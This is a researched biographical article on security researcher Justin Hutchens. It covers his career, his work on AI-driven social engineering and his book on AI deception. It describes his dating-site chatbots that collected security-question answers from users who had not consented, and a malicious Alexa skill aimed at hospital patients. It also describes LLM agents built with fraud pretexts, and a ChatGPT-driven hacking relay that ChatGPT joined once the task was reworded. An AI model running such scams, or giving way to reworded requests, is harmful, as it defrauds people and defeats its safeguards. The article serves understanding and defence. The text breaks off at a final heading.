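# Justin Hutchens: security researcher, social engineering specialist and author on AI deception

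## Who is Justin Hutchens, and what has their career been?

Justin "Hutch" Hutchens is an American security researcher and author who works on social engineering, which means manipulating people, rather than breaking technology, to get into systems or obtain information or money. Hutchens began in US Air Force network defence, then moved into consulting, where clients paid for attacks on their own systems and staff. Hutchens later worked on research and innovation at Trace3, a technology consultancy in Irvine, California.

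Hutchens is notable mainly for warning early about AI deception. In October 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Hutchens spoke at a hacker conference in San Diego about chatbots that trick people on dating sites. Hutchens later built a new version with large language models (AI systems trained to predict text, which lets them converse and write code) and wrote *The Language of Deception: Weaponizing Next Generation AI*, which Wiley published in 2024.

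The evidence about Hutchens's career is thin in places, and Hutchens supplied most of it, in interviews and in short biographies for talks and books. Conference programmes, publishers' listings and a company announcement establish only some of the dates.

### Social engineering, penetration tests and red teams

In an interview for *Adversarial AI's Advance* (2024), a podcast episode from the identity security company CyberArk, Hutchens divided cyberattacks into two kinds, while admitting that the division was probably too simple. Hackers break into the technology, while social engineers manipulate the people who already have access to it. Hutchens considers social engineering more effective in most cases, because even a very secure system has users, and an attacker who can manipulate a user can generally get in.

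Social engineers need a pretext, a false identity and story that small details make convincing to the target. Rachel Tobac, a professional social engineer, gave an example in New America's *A Human to Know*. An employee posts a photo of their work anniversary balloons, with a laptop in the background. Tobac can read from the screen which browser, operating system and mail program the company uses, and prepare an attack that fits those versions. If there is a picture of a dog on the desk, Tobac plays a recording of barking during the phone call, they start talking about dogs, and the employee is then more likely to click on a link. In a social engineering assessment, the company agrees to such calls in advance, and the tester reports which approaches worked so that the company can train its staff.

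That kind of assessment can form part of a penetration test, an authorised attack on an organisation's systems or staff to find weaknesses before criminals do. Client and tester normally agree beforehand on what the tester may touch, and the tester then looks for as many weaknesses as time allows. Hutchens has done this work and has also worked on red teams, which are groups hired to imitate real attackers. A red team usually pursues one goal, such as reaching the payroll database, by whatever route works. It often gives the client's defenders no warning, so the client also learns whether anyone notices. Greg Hatcher, who did red teaming after seven years in Army special operations, told a Forcepoint podcast that it is for top-tier companies that have already been through penetration testing.

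### From the Air Force to Trace3

In the Air Force, Hutchens helped defend a network of more than 55,000 systems, according to the author biography in Hutchens's *Kali Linux Network Scanning Cookbook* (2014). Hutchens worked as an intrusion detection specialist, watching the network for signs of attackers. Hutchens also did vulnerability analysis, which meant finding machines that an attacker could exploit, for instance because they lacked the latest updates, and malware forensics, which meant examining infected computers to work out what a malicious program had done and how it got there.

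Hutchens (2016) gave the San Diego talk, *OkStupid and Plenty of Phish*, under an earlier nickname. The biography for that talk lists five years in the Air Force, working in cyber warfare, threat intelligence and vulnerability management. Neither biography dates the service, and Hutchens's own estimates of time in the field do not quite agree. In April 2023, in ITSPmagazine's *Ethical Dilemmas in the Age of AI* (2023), Hutchens claimed about 15 years in information security, which points to a start around 2008. A year later, on the CyberArk podcast, Hutchens claimed close to 20 years, which points to around 2005.

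Hutchens probably moved from the network defence job to security consulting in 2013 or 2014, while the *Kali Linux Network Scanning Cookbook* was in preparation. An older biography, still attached to one bookseller's listing of the book, lists Hutchens in the network defence job. The biography in the book itself, which Packt published on 21 August 2014, describes Hutchens as a security consultant. The five years therefore began no later than 2009.

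Hutchens told CyberArk that the public sector needed cybersecurity people much more than private companies did in those early days, and that private consulting was the next step after leaving. On Barcode, a security podcast, Hutchens recalled becoming very interested in penetration testing and hacking while still in the Air Force. By Hutchens's account, "a large number of years" of red teaming and penetration testing followed.

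It is less clear who employed Hutchens as a consultant. Helion's *Justin Hutchens*, an undated author page at a Polish bookseller, describes Hutchens as a senior security consultant at GuidePoint Security, an American security firm, whose daily work was penetration testing. The claim is plausible, but that page is the only source for it. The 2016 conference biography mentions consulting without naming an employer. It is unknown when Hutchens joined or left GuidePoint, or whether they worked elsewhere between GuidePoint and the next job on record.

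That job was at Set Solutions, a cybersecurity consultancy in Houston. The start date is again missing, but by April 2023 Hutchens was its Director of Security Research and Development and also taught cybersecurity for the University of Texas at Austin, according to ITSPmagazine. Hutchens has said they moved from testing to research because they liked building tools and were increasingly interested in machine learning, which a research job gave more room for.

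Hutchens came to Trace3 when it bought Set Solutions. Gately (2023), in *Trace3 Acquires Set Solutions to Deepen Cybersecurity Capabilities*, reported the purchase on 4 April 2023. In its announcement, Trace3 described Set Solutions as a cybersecurity consulting and procurement business and presented the deal as a way to expand in the southern United States. The listing for Hutchens's conference talk later that month, *CatPhish Automation*, still gives the research title, now at "Set Solutions, A Trace3 Company". By 17 April 2024, when the CyberArk interview appeared, Hutchens had become an innovation principal at Trace3, a post that involves following venture capital investment and advising customers on new technology.

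### Degrees and certifications

Hutchens had a bachelor's degree in information technology by 2014 and a master's in information systems by 2016. His speaker page for RMISC 2025, a security conference in Colorado, also lists a master's in business administration.

Hutchens's 2014 biography lists eight professional certifications. The 2016 biography adds the GPEN, a penetration testing certificate, and Helion adds one in mobile application testing. Employers value two of these most, and the two test very different things.

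The Offensive Security Certified Professional (OSCP) is a practical exam. Candidates get access to a private network of unfamiliar machines and about 24 hours to break into as many as they can. They then have another day to write the kind of report a client would receive, with steps that someone else could repeat.

The Certified Information Systems Security Professional (CISSP) requires a written exam on the whole field of security, including risk management, cryptography, network design and software security. The exam involves no hacking and tests knowledge of how an organisation is supposed to protect its systems, rather than the ability to attack them, which an OSCP holder has shown. Full certification also requires five years of paid work in security, though a degree can replace one of them.

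The other certificates in the 2014 biography also cover both attack and defense. Some are in ethical hacking and web application testing, and others are in incident handling and computer forensics. This mix fits Hutchens's career at the time, which had just moved from defending a network to attacking networks professionally.

### The Kali Linux books

Hutchens's first publications were technical and did not concern AI. They began with articles on forensic analysis and ethical hacking, some in *eForensics Magazine* and *Hakin9*, followed by a video course for Packt, *Kali Linux - Backtrack Evolved: Assuring Security by Penetration Testing*. Kali Linux is a free version of Linux that comes with a large collection of security testing tools. Its developers released it in 2013 to replace an earlier system called BackTrack, hence the course's title.

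The *Cookbook* followed in 2014. It runs to 452 pages and contains more than 90 "recipes", short worked exercises in network scanning, which is how a tester finds out what is on a network before attacking it. The chapters go roughly in the order of a real test:

- **Preparation.** The reader sets up a practice network, so as to have something to scan legally.
- **Discovery.** The first scans establish which machines are switched on and reachable.
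- **Port scanning.** A port is a numbered address at which a program on a machine accepts connections. Under TCP, the protocol behind most web traffic, a scanner asks to open a connection and an open port agrees to it. UDP, the other common protocol, has no such exchange, so silence may mean that the port is open or that a firewall dropped the question.
- **Fingerprinting.** From the way a service answers, the tester works out what software it is and which version.
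- **Vulnerability scanning.** The tester checks those versions and settings for known weaknesses.

Later chapters cover denial of service (flooding or crashing a system so nobody can use it), web applications, and scripts that run Kali's tools automatically.

Throughout the book, readers write small scanning tools as well as using ready-made ones, on the idea that someone who has built a scanner understands what its results mean. The publisher aimed the book at both security professionals and "casual security enthusiasts", and promised something for people new to Kali. But it also assumed some basic experience of security testing, so a complete beginner would probably have struggled.

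A second edition of *Kali Linux Network Scanning Cookbook* (Hixon, 2017) came out in May 2017 at 634 pages. The publisher's listing names Michael Hixon, a penetration tester, as its author, while Helion also lists the edition under Hutchens. It covers a newer version of Kali, 2016.2. One of the main tools it teaches is Burp Suite, which testers use to intercept and alter traffic between a browser and a website.

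### Blog, podcasts and talks

Hutchens's public work after the *Cookbook* is mostly about people and AI, and appears under two nicknames. Hutchens went by "Gordo" at the 2016 talk and is still listed as *Justin Hutchens / Gordo* on InfoconDB, an archive of hacker conferences. Hutchens had switched to "Hutch" by April 2023 and has used it since, without giving a public reason for the change.

The project that ties the work together is Sociosploit, a research blog. Hutchens describes its subject as "exploitation opportunities on the social web", and starts from the premise that most people do not understand technology and that a social engineer can exploit the gap. The blog's starting date is not public. The rest of the record is easier to date:

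- **October 2016, ToorCon, San Diego.** "OkStupid and Plenty of Phish", a 20-minute talk on the dating-site chatbots. In 2023 Hutchens recalled presenting such a project at ToorCon "almost a decade ago", which, if it was the same talk, stretches six and a half years a little.
- **2019, 2021, 2022, 2023 and 2024, HOU.SEC.CON., Houston.** CYBR.HAK.CAST's *Slop Squatting with Justin "Hutch" Hutchens*, a later podcast episode, has links to four of these talks. For 2023 the source is Farnum and Van Ryder, in *Researching AI Before it was Cool with Justin "Hutch" Hutchens*, who interviewed Hutchens as a speaker at that year's event. Michael Farnum founded the conference and has also worked at Set Solutions, as RSA Conference's *Michael Farnum* records, so the repeated invitations are weaker evidence of outside recognition than they look.
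- **25 April 2023, RSA Conference, San Francisco.** Two sessions at one of the industry's largest events: "CatPhish Automation", on AI in social engineering, and a group discussion on the ethics of rapid AI development. SonicWall's *RSA Report*, a security vendor's account of the conference, confirms that Hutchens showed the audience the code and commands behind such an attack.
- **2023, Cyber Cognition.** Hutchens began this podcast on AI and the future of technology as its only host. The Cyber Cognition Podcast dates the recording of one interview to October 2023.
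- **By April 2024, Cyber Cognition with Len Noe.** Noe, a hacker at CyberArk who has microchips implanted in their body, became permanent co-host after one appearance as a guest. The two had met some years earlier, when Hutchens was co-hosting another podcast, *Ready, Set, Secure*. Later episodes on The Cyber Cognition Podcast's current feed deal with intellectual property, research on AI alignment, and deepfakes made with OpenAI's video generator Sora 2.
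- **2025, RMISC, Colorado.** Hutchens appeared as a speaker from Trace3.

Hutchens's biographies, including the one in ITSPmagazine's *Hutch*, list the Las Vegas hacker conference DEF CON among the places where Hutchens has spoken, but they give neither a year nor a title for the talk, so the claim rests on those biographies alone. The same is true of the Texas Cyber Summit. McKay (2024), in *DEF CON's 'vishing' competition shows off social engineering tricks*, reported that teams of social engineers at DEF CON sit in a soundproof booth and phone unsuspecting employees to see who can extract the most information.

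## How did Hutchens come to study deception by machines, and what did the experiments show?

Hutchens traces an interest in deception to losing an email account in 2004. Gmail was then new and invitation-only, and Hutchens, a high school senior, boasted about having an account. At a party, an acquaintance started a conversation about childhood pets, and Hutchens joined in. The next day Hutchens could not log in. The acquaintance had learned the name of Hutchens's first pet, which was the answer to the account's security question, and used it to reset the password.

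The only source for the story is Hutchens, who told it in *The Language of Deception*, an ITSPmagazine podcast interview from the week the book came out. In 2004, Hutchens could already write code and had exploited some systems, but had never considered that someone could take over an account without finding a technical flaw.

Later, as a penetration tester, Hutchens found that social engineering worked well but was slow. A social engineer has to win people's trust one person at a time, while a script can repeat a technical attack a thousand times a second. Hutchens began to wonder whether software could hold the conversations instead.

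By then Hutchens knew some machine learning from a hobby. On Barcode, Hutchens recalled writing trading programs to try to beat the financial markets. Some of the models predicted a category, such as whether a price was about to rise or fall, and others predicted a number, such as the price itself. The programs did not make Hutchens rich, which Hutchens attributes to efficient markets, where prices already reflect most of what a program could learn from the data. But the hobby gave Hutchens practice with these methods well before most people in security had any.

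### The dating-site chatbots

Hutchens wrote in *The Language of Deception* that the first project began in 2014. It led to the ToorCon talk of October 2016. Hutchens chose dating sites because of the Gmail incident. People who are getting to know each other expect personal questions, so a question about a first pet raises no suspicion.

The chatbots drew on the work of hobbyists who competed to write programs that could pass a Turing test, in which a judge must tell from conversation alone whether the other party is a machine. According to Hutchens's abstract for the talk, these programs combined rules of thumb, machine learning and approximate text matching, which lets a program recognise misspelled messages. Hutchens built them into a toolkit that ran on OkCupid and Plenty of Fish. The bots made conversation and, at a random point, asked a question also used for account recovery, such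 as the name of a pet, the street where the person grew up or their school mascot.

Hutchens described the recovery questions in later interviews. The 2016 abstract lists more uses, including spreading malware, phishing and getting into corporate networks, and promises ways to find the employees of a particular company or government agency on a dating site. It is unclear how many of these uses Hutchens tried on real users.

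The idea of automating social engineering was not new, and Hutchens was not the only person putting chatbots on OkCupid. BuzzFeed News' *Meet The Robot That's Trying To Seduce Women On OkCupid* describes an experimenter named Hunt who set up a deliberately vague profile, passed each incoming message to the web chatbot Cleverbot and sent back its reply. Hutchens added automation and an attacker's goal. Hutchens has compared the 2016 bots to Cleverbot and said that in a long conversation it would have been very apparent that the other party was a machine.

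Hutchens told Barcode that the bots succeeded about 5% of the time in conversations of 10 to 20 exchanges. That rate would be too low for a human con artist, but it is good enough for a program that can run continuously. At 5%, 4,000 conversations would yield about 200 answers, and a person who managed 20 conversations a day would need about 200 days to collect as many.

The evidence for the 5% figure is much weaker than the argument built on it. In these interviews, Hutchens mentions thousands of people but gives no exact sample size, and does not say whether the percentage includes people who stopped replying early. In April 2023 Hutchens gave ITSPmagazine a looser figure, "less than 10%". The 2016 abstract contains no results, and although Hutchens says a research paper accompanied the talk, no copy seems to be online. Without a published sample size or method, the figure is best treated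 as a recollection. The argument from scale depends little on the exact rate, since at 2% the same 4,000 conversations would still yield 80 answers.

An attacker who has the answer to a security question may still not get into the account. The attacker must also work out which email address or username belongs to the person behind the dating profile, and the service has to ask that particular question. The answer must match what the person typed when they set up the account, which may have been a nickname or a deliberate lie. Even then, the service may send the reset link to another address or ask for a code from the owner's phone. Hutchens points out that such second checks were much less common at the time and that the right answer was often enough. That is plausible, but he speaks only of "potential credentials" and doesn't say how many of the 200 answers would have worked.

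### The hospital Alexa demonstration

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some hospitals gave patients Amazon's Alexa voice assistants as an alternative to the nurse call button. Hutchens looked for a way to use such a device against patients, and told ITSPmagazine that the attack required less than one minute of physical access, which any patient in the room would have. If a patient later asked Alexa to tell the nurse that they needed medicine, the device would ask for their name and Social Security number, supposedly to verify their identity, and send the answers to the attacker's server.

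The pretext is clever because hospitals ask patients to confirm their identity, and the voice comes from a device the hospital put there.

Hutchens presented the work as "Alexa, Have You Been Compromised?" at DEF CON 29 in 2021, in the IoT Village, a side event on internet-connected devices. Handelman reposted the video that November in *DEFCON 29 IoT Village*. The post dates one of the DEF CON appearances that are undated in Hutchens's biographies.

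In the interview, Hutchens described the attack as swapping out the language model in the Alexa system, which is probably a loose description. Amazon's servers do most of the interpreting of what a user says to Alexa, and a minute alone with the device does not give anyone control over them. The captions in the book's chapter on the future refer instead to "custom Alexa skills" and to information that a user discloses to "the app". A skill is an add-on app for Alexa, and the example request, in which the patient asks Alexa to "tell my nurse" something, is phrased the way people address a skill. Hutchens therefore most likely added a malicious app and left Alexa's own software unchanged. Amazon's developer tools also use the term "language model" for the phrases that a skill recognises, which may explain his wording. The video of the talk should show which method he used.

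The difference matters because adding an app is much easier than replacing the model, and the hospital can prevent it by locking down the device's settings. It also matters for the book, where Hutchens develops the general idea of replacing the "mind" of a familiar machine and calls it a "disembodiment attack".

Hutchens also reports no trial of the attack with patients, so nobody knows how many would have given their number to a speaker on the bedside table. One compromised device could automatically question every patient who later used that room, but someone would have to visit each device in person, so the attack scales far less well than a dating bot.

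### Conversational agents with a pretext

Hutchens noticed OpenAI's GPT models in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and went back to the old research with GPT-3. The difference from the 2016 chatbots was very large. Those had needed rules written in advance, whereas GPT-3 could reply sensibly to almost anything. By the book's account, Hutchens presented the results at DEF CON's AI Village on 20 June 2022, when the room never held more than 50 people at a time. (The date must be a slip, since DEF CON took place in August that year.)

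Each of the agents received three pieces of information: who it was pretending to be, what it was trying to obtain, and whom it was talking to. An attacker could fill in the last part automatically from the target's public profile, much as a human social engineer reads someone's LinkedIn page before calling. Hutchens built three versions:

- **Help desk.** The agent posed as a member of the company's technical support staff who needed the target's password to carry out a critical update.
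- **Social Security Administration.** The agent told the target that their Social Security number had been compromised and offered free credit monitoring, for which the target only had to confirm some personal details, including the number.
- **Supplier invoice fraud.** The agent posed as an employee of a supplier whose bank account had been compromised, and asked the target to send future payments to a new one.

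These are all old scams, but Hutchens was impressed that the agents used standard persuasion techniques that nobody had told them to use. They said that management was behind the request, or that they would be in trouble if the target refused. They were also friendly and helpful first, so that the target would want to return the favour. Hutchens concluded that such skills were already "baked into" the models. That seems right, since the models learned from enormous amounts of human writing. The pretexts also contributed, because anyone asked to play a support worker who needs a password by the end of the day would probably mention the boss.

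Such agents were much harder to build with GPT-3 than with the models that followed. GPT-3 only continued the text it received and had no separate place to give it a role, so Hutchens had to write an invented earlier conversation in which the supposed support worker was already asking for a password. The target never saw this text, but it was part of GPT-3's input, and the most likely continuation was for the support worker to keep asking. After every message, the program added the new lines to the transcript and sent it back to the model, which made the exchange seem like an ongoing conversation.

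OpenAI trained the later models to follow instructions, and its interface for programmers has a place to describe the role and the goal, so the invented conversation was no longer necessary. These models still predict text, and the instructions are part of the text they work from, but an attacker no longer needs to understand this to use them. The companies also trained the models to refuse harmful requests, but Hutchens found these safeguards weak. He told ITSPmagazine in April 2023 that many of the restrictions on the ChatGPT website did not apply to programs that connected to the model directly.

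Hutchens's accounts differ on which model ran the agents. The ITSPmagazine interview refers to GPT-3, while on Barcode he described the experiments as a test of "safe" systems like GPT-4. The best documented runs are those for which his book prints the code and full conversations. O'Reilly's *LLM Pretext Engineering*, the opening of the book's second appendix, gives their model as gpt-3.5-turbo and their date as 4 March 2023, ten days before OpenAI released GPT-4. Hutchens may well have repeated the tests on several models.

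According to the same appendix, the target in these transcripts was simulated. Hutchens supplied sample replies on the target's behalf, and the agent responded to them. The transcripts therefore show that a cheap, widely available model could maintain a fraudulent role through a conversation and adapt to the replies. They don't measure how often a real person would have handed over a password, and there is no figure comparable to the 5% for these much better systems.

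Other researchers were reaching similar conclusions. Soon after ChatGPT came out, Computer Weekly reported that the security company WithSecure had studied GPT-3 and found that criminals could already use such models to make the social engineering in their attacks more effective. Hutchens had started earlier than most, but by 2023 the concern was common in the industry.

Hutchens presented the agents to a much larger audience at the RSA Conference in April 2023, in the talk "CatPhish Automation". The title combines phishing with catfishing, luring someone into a relationship with a fake online identity. In the abstract, Hutchens argued that malicious bots, though not new, had become dramatically more sophisticated. Hutchens had told ITSPmagazine that the talk would also cover defences, and that its main purpose was to get organisations to start thinking about them.

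### The command-and-control prototype

The fourth project had no human target. Malware on a compromised computer normally receives instructions from a human attacker through a channel called command and control, but Hutchens used ChatGPT in place of the attacker.

O'Reilly's *Weaponizing Technical Intelligence*, the opening of the book's eighth chapter, explains the reasoning behind it. As a by-product of learning language, large language models learned to write code and structured data, which computers use to exchange requests. A model that can write these can operate other software as well as talk to people.

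Hutchens connected the model to a machine running Kali Linux, the subject of the *Cookbook*. The model's goal was to break into a computer at a given address. It proposed a command, a short relay program ran it and returned the output, and the model chose the next step. Hutchens estimated the relay at about 20 lines of code. ChatGPT refused to help when Hutchens described the job as hacking, but complied when he gave it a more respectable description.

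The model worked much as a beginner would. It scanned the target to see which services were running, found a remote login service and a web server, and chose tools suited to each, including one that guesses passwords. These steps roughly follow the order of the chapters in the *Cookbook* and most other introductions to penetration testing, so the routine probably appeared many times in the model's training data. It was new, however, for the results to be read and the next step adapted without a human involved.

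Hutchens compared the model's ability to that of a junior penetration tester in one interview and a "proficient script kiddie" in another, meaning someone who runs other people's tools without fully understanding them. Hutchens did not claim in either interview that the model got in. A company that monitors its network also has a good chance of noticing password guessing.

Calling the prototype "malware" is also a slight overstatement, because the model directed tools on the tester's own machine, whereas malware runs on the victim's. An attacker could in principle install a similar relay on a compromised computer, but it would have to keep contacting OpenAI, which could close the account. Hutchens saw the prototype as an early sign of what larger models would do, and expected the gap between it and skilled human attackers to close within a few years.

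### Experimenting on people without their consent

Unlike a penetration tester's clients, the people on OkCupid and Plenty of Fish had not agreed to be tested. They thought they were talking to a possible partner, but a program was collecting answers that might have been used to get into their accounts. In 2016 Hutchens seemed untroubled by this sort of thing, and his speaker biography for ToorCon cheerfully mentions more than a decade of "violating terms of service".

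By late 2023 Hutchens had changed their mind about the dating-site study. They told ITSPmagazine that running it on thousands of users who had never agreed to it was probably wrong, and that they had therefore not deployed the GPT-3 systems on the public. The opening of the book's first appendix, *Bot Automation* (O'Reilly), likewise warns readers that bots like these usually break a platform's rules and may be illegal. The chapter on the agents, *Weaponizing Social Intelligence* (O'Reilly), opens with the line from *Jurassic Park* about scientists who never stopped to ask whether they should.

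"Probably" is an understatement. In *about sociosploit*, Hutchens calls the blog an "academic research initiative", and a university would normally have sent a study like this to an ethics board. Such boards sometimes allow deception, but they generally want the risk to be small and the participants to learn the truth afterwards. Hutchens has not said whether anyone reviewed the study, whether he told the users, or what happened to their answers.

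Hutchens's later restraint limited the evidence. The only success rate with real people comes from the study Hutchens regrets, which tested chatbots that were obsolete within a few years. Testing the newer agents properly would have required volunteers who had agreed in advance to some deception, or a company willing to let Hutchens try the agents on its staff, as in an ordinary social engineering assessment.

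Hutchens published the code for the later prototypes in the book's appendices and online. Whether to publish attack code is a separate ethical question that security researchers have argued about for decades. Publication helps defenders understand an attack, but it also saves criminals some work. Here it probably saved them little, because the relay was short and the hard part, the language model, was already available to anyone with an OpenAI account.

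## What does The Language of Deception argue?

Hutchens wrote *The Language of Deception* to separate the real risks of AI from what the security industry calls FUD (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Hutchens thinks people worry too much about machines becoming conscious and too little about criminals and governments using machines that talk like people.

Sellers and reviewers give different years for the book, probably because Wiley released the e-book before the paperback. Of two German booksellers, Lehmanns dates the e-book to 22 November 2023 and Schweitzer dates the paperback to 1 January 2024. In *Book*, an ITSPmagazine podcast interview from the week of publication, Hutchens said he decided to write it after ChatGPT made an obscure subject popular. He then wrote at least 900 words a day for several months, and editing with Wiley took several more.

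The main text has eleven chapters and is 294 pages long. The early chapters cover the psychology and history of social engineering, and the middle ones explain language models and how attackers could use them. Chapter 10 is about the future, and chapter 11, the shortest at 12 pages, is about remedies. Hutchens wrote the chapters for general readers and put the code in seven appendices, which cover the experiments and topics such as getting past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out.

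### The "sentience scare"

Hutchens uses the term "sentience scare" for the fear that AI will become conscious, put its own interests above humanity's and try to destroy us. In the fifth chapter, *Consciousness, Sentience, and Understanding*, he calls this fear "a major distraction", but he does not dismiss it merely because it sounds like science fiction, since some old science-fiction themes have come true.

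His case against it rests on how the models work. A large language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates which token is likely to come next. It adds a token, then repeats the process with the longer text. The models Hutchens discusses use a design called a transformer, which can draw on the other tokens in the text when processing each one. Hutchens told ITSPmagazine that the system is ultimately "just an autocomplete engine", however human the result sounds.

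In the sixth chapter, *The Imitation Game*, Hutchens supports this with a passage from Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London. Shanahan argues that whether a model is answering questions, translating or writing screenplays, it is generating statistically likely continuations of text. On this view, a chatbot that writes about being lonely has learned how people write about loneliness.

This explains why a chatbot's claim to have feelings is poor evidence that it has any. It doesn't rule out feelings, because we can't tell what goes on inside a system just from what it produces. Hutchens partly concedes this. He told ITSPmagazine that getting very good at autocomplete requires something like an understanding of how words relate logically, and in the first chapter he describes the result as "probably not alive or conscious" but far more than statistics. That is hard to reconcile with chapter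 6, where he calls the models a spectacle of lights and mirrors and "ultimately only that".

Hutchens was also more cautious on Barcode. He thought current systems were probably nowhere near consciousness, but said that nobody can measure subjective experience even in humans, and that the answer depends partly on one's view of how the mind works. This is reasonable, but it does not support his stronger claim that most of the fear comes from "a profound misunderstanding of the technology". Some people who take machine consciousness seriously understand transformers well and disagree with him about minds.

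His main argument doesn't depend on the stronger claim. A program, like a con artist, can convincingly express sympathy for a victim without feeling it.

### Fluency as a weapon

Hutchens begins the positive case with *The Positronic Man*, a 1992 novel by Isaac Asimov and Robert Silverberg. Its robots can learn to make coffee or sweep a floor but are hopeless at humour and emotion. Hutchens observes that real AI programs could joke and comfort people before any could reliably take out the rubbish.

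Hutchens attributes language models' social intelligence to their training data. He uses the term to mean understanding social situations and adapting to other people's feelings and intentions. He cites the psychologist Ronald Riggio, who holds that people mostly learn it from experience. A newly trained model has no social experience, but it has processed an enormous number of written conversations between people. Hutchens concludes that we gave machines our language so that we could control them more easily, but also gave them a means of controlling us. He says that people hacked machines for decades by learning their languages, and that now "machines will hack humans".

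The second danger is models' fluency in computer languages, which the command-and-control prototype relied on. Hutchens told Barcode that a model can even use an unfamiliar interface correctly after reading its specification.

In both cases Hutchens blames the user. He does not consider the technology inherently deceptive, and he uses it to speed up his own work. He also plays down the danger to people who know they are using a chatbot. It may make things up, but an informed user can allow for that. He worries more about people who don't know they are talking to a machine.

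### Natural Turing tests

Hutchens argues that whenever a stranger sends a message, the question now arises of whether the sender is a machine. He calls this a natural Turing test. Alan Turing proposed the original test, which he called the imitation game, in 1950 as a deliberate experiment. The natural test happens without anyone arranging it or telling the recipient about it, and a wrong answer may cost the recipient money.

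He does not recommend assuming that every stranger is a machine, only keeping the possibility in mind. To show how common bots are, he told ITSPmagazine that an annual report by the security company Imperva had found "significantly more bot traffic than human traffic" on the internet. He warned that he did not remember the figures, and he seems to have been wrong. Imperva put bots at 47.4% of traffic in 2022, just under half. Most of these bots also never talk to anyone, since the category includes programs that index or copy web pages, so the figure says little about how often a stranger in a chat is a machine. (Imperva was also a sponsor of the episode.)

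Sean Martin, the host, asked whether the distinction matters at all, since you should refuse anyone who asks for your credit card number under false pretences, human or not. Hutchens agreed about the individual case, but said the distinction matters a great deal for society because of scale.

### Does automation remove the limit on fraud?

Only so many people will take part in crime. Hutchens pointed out that phone scams often operate from poor countries, where organisers exploit people in bad situations to make the calls. A criminal with a language model does not need those people and, Hutchens said, "can scale that infinitely" as long as he can pay for the computing.

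The part about labour is persuasive. Gangs in South-East Asia have trafficked people into guarded compounds and forced them to run online scams, which they would be unlikely to do if willing staff were easy to find.

The computing is also very cheap. In March 2023 OpenAI charged $0.002 per 1,000 tokens for gpt-3.5-turbo, the model in Hutchens's printed transcripts. Suppose a scam conversation has 20 exchanges of about 100 tokens each, plus 300 tokens of instructions. Since the program resends the whole transcript every time, the model processes about 27,000 tokens, which costs roughly five cents. At that rate, 4,000 conversations cost a little over $200. If the agent did no better than the 5% that Hutchens recalls for the dating bots, each useful answer would cost about a dollar.

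But "infinitely" is wrong, because computing is not the only other thing a fraudster needs:

- **Access to victims.** Every bot needs an account or a phone number, and platforms close accounts that message thousands of strangers.
- **A way to collect the money.** In the supplier invoice scam, someone has to control the bank account that receives the payment. Fraudsters often use money mules, people who pass stolen funds through their own accounts, and a chatbot cannot replace them.
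- **People who still respond.** Hutchens told ITSPmagazine that he no longer answers calls from unknown numbers because so many are scams. If others do the same, each additional attempt brings in less.

So automation removes the need for accomplices who talk to victims, but not for some others, such as money mules. It could still lead to far more fraud, especially when the attacker wants a password or a Social Security number, which can be collected without a mule.

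### Gabon and the loss of trust

Hutchens expects a second kind of harm when people who know that fakes exist stop believing things that are true. His main example is Gabon. He told ITSPmagazine that the country's leader disappeared from view after a stroke, then gave a speech in which he spoke with difficulty and hardly moved one arm. A rumour spread that the speech was a deepfake and the leader was dead, and people tried to overthrow the government. Hutchens concludes that the insurrection happened merely because people knew deepfakes were possible.

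The outline is right. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in October 2018 and recorded a New Year's address while recovering abroad. Some of his opponents suggested the address was a deepfake. On 7 January 2019 a group of soldiers seized the state radio station, and security forces put down the attempted coup within hours. Bongo was alive and stayed in office until another coup in August 2023.

There is little evidence that suspicion of a deepfake caused the coup attempt. In their broadcast, the soldiers complained that the address had strengthened doubts about Bongo's ability to govern. That complaint was about a sick president, and they could have made it even if they believed the video was real. Bongo's long absence and the government's secrecy about his health had already fed rumours, and suspicion of a deepfake probably made a tense situation worse.

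Hutchens also mentions a false image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which he says caused "a significant dive" in the stock market. The image spread on Twitter in May 2023, and the S&P 500 share index fell by about 0.3% before recovering within minutes. The incident shows how quickly a fake can have an effect, though the effect in this case was small.

Hutchens worries more broadly that people who cannot tell what is real will fall back on what they already believe and talk only to people they already know. This would make them safer from fraud but more polarised, and they would miss chances to meet new people.

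### Disembodiment attacks and flash wars

Hutchens opens the tenth chapter, *The Future*, by observing that AI had begun to speed up its own development because programmers were already using it to write code for new systems. The risks he then discusses are more speculative.

A disembodiment attack exploits the assumption that a familiar body comes with a familiar mind. People assume this because it is always true of their friends, but an attacker could replace a robot's software without changing its body. Hutchens told Barcode that the Alexa project was an early example, though that attack probably only added an app. He compared the household version to an "evil maid" attack, in which someone tampers with a device its owner has left unattended, except that here the maid is a robot kept in the house.

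Technically, this is ordinary tampering, and a manufacturer can make it much harder by building the robot to run only software with the company's digital signature. Hutchens adds that people learn to distrust a strange email address, but a robot would look the same after being compromised.

A flash war would begin with lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. Hutchens expects states to adopt them because waiting for a human slows the response. If rival states both adopt them, their weapons may react to each other, and the fighting could escalate before anyone understands what is happening. This is analogous to a flash crash, in which trading programs react to one another and prices collapse. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost almost 1,000 points, about 9%, and regained most of it within the hour.

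Hutchens imagined an entire global conflict in which "no human ever made a single call". The analogy with automated trading doesn't support going that far. Trades take a fraction of a second, whereas drones and missiles have to travel and armies run out of ammunition, so leaders would usually have some time to step in. It seems much more likely that a short automated clash would kill people and leaders would then feel bound to retaliate. But the analogy is too mild in one respect, since missile strikes can't be undone, whereas exchanges can halt trading and cancel trades after a crash.

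### Does the argument cover misaligned AI?

The alignment problem is the difficulty of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. A misaligned system might competently pursue some other goal and resist correction because correction would interfere with that goal. It would not need to be conscious to do this. Hutchens's own command-and-control prototype pursued a goal, and we need not assume it felt anything. Showing that AI is not sentient therefore does not reduce the risk from misalignment.

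Hutchens rejects the scare over AI sentience but still appears to take the alignment problem seriously. Wiley's description of the book lists it among the "speculative future risks", along with disembodiment attacks and flash wars. On Barcode, he also worried about a "superintelligence that far exceeds what humans are capable of", built with too little regard for safety.

It does conflict with his summary of the book for ITSPmagazine, where he said that the problem was people with malicious intent and "not the machines". That summary fits the fraud and hacking chapters well. It does not fit misalignment, or even flash wars, in which states deploy the weapons deliberately but none of them intends the war. The sentience scare combines two claims, that AI will become conscious and that it will act against human interests, and Hutchens's argument about autocomplete addresses only the first.

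### Signing everything

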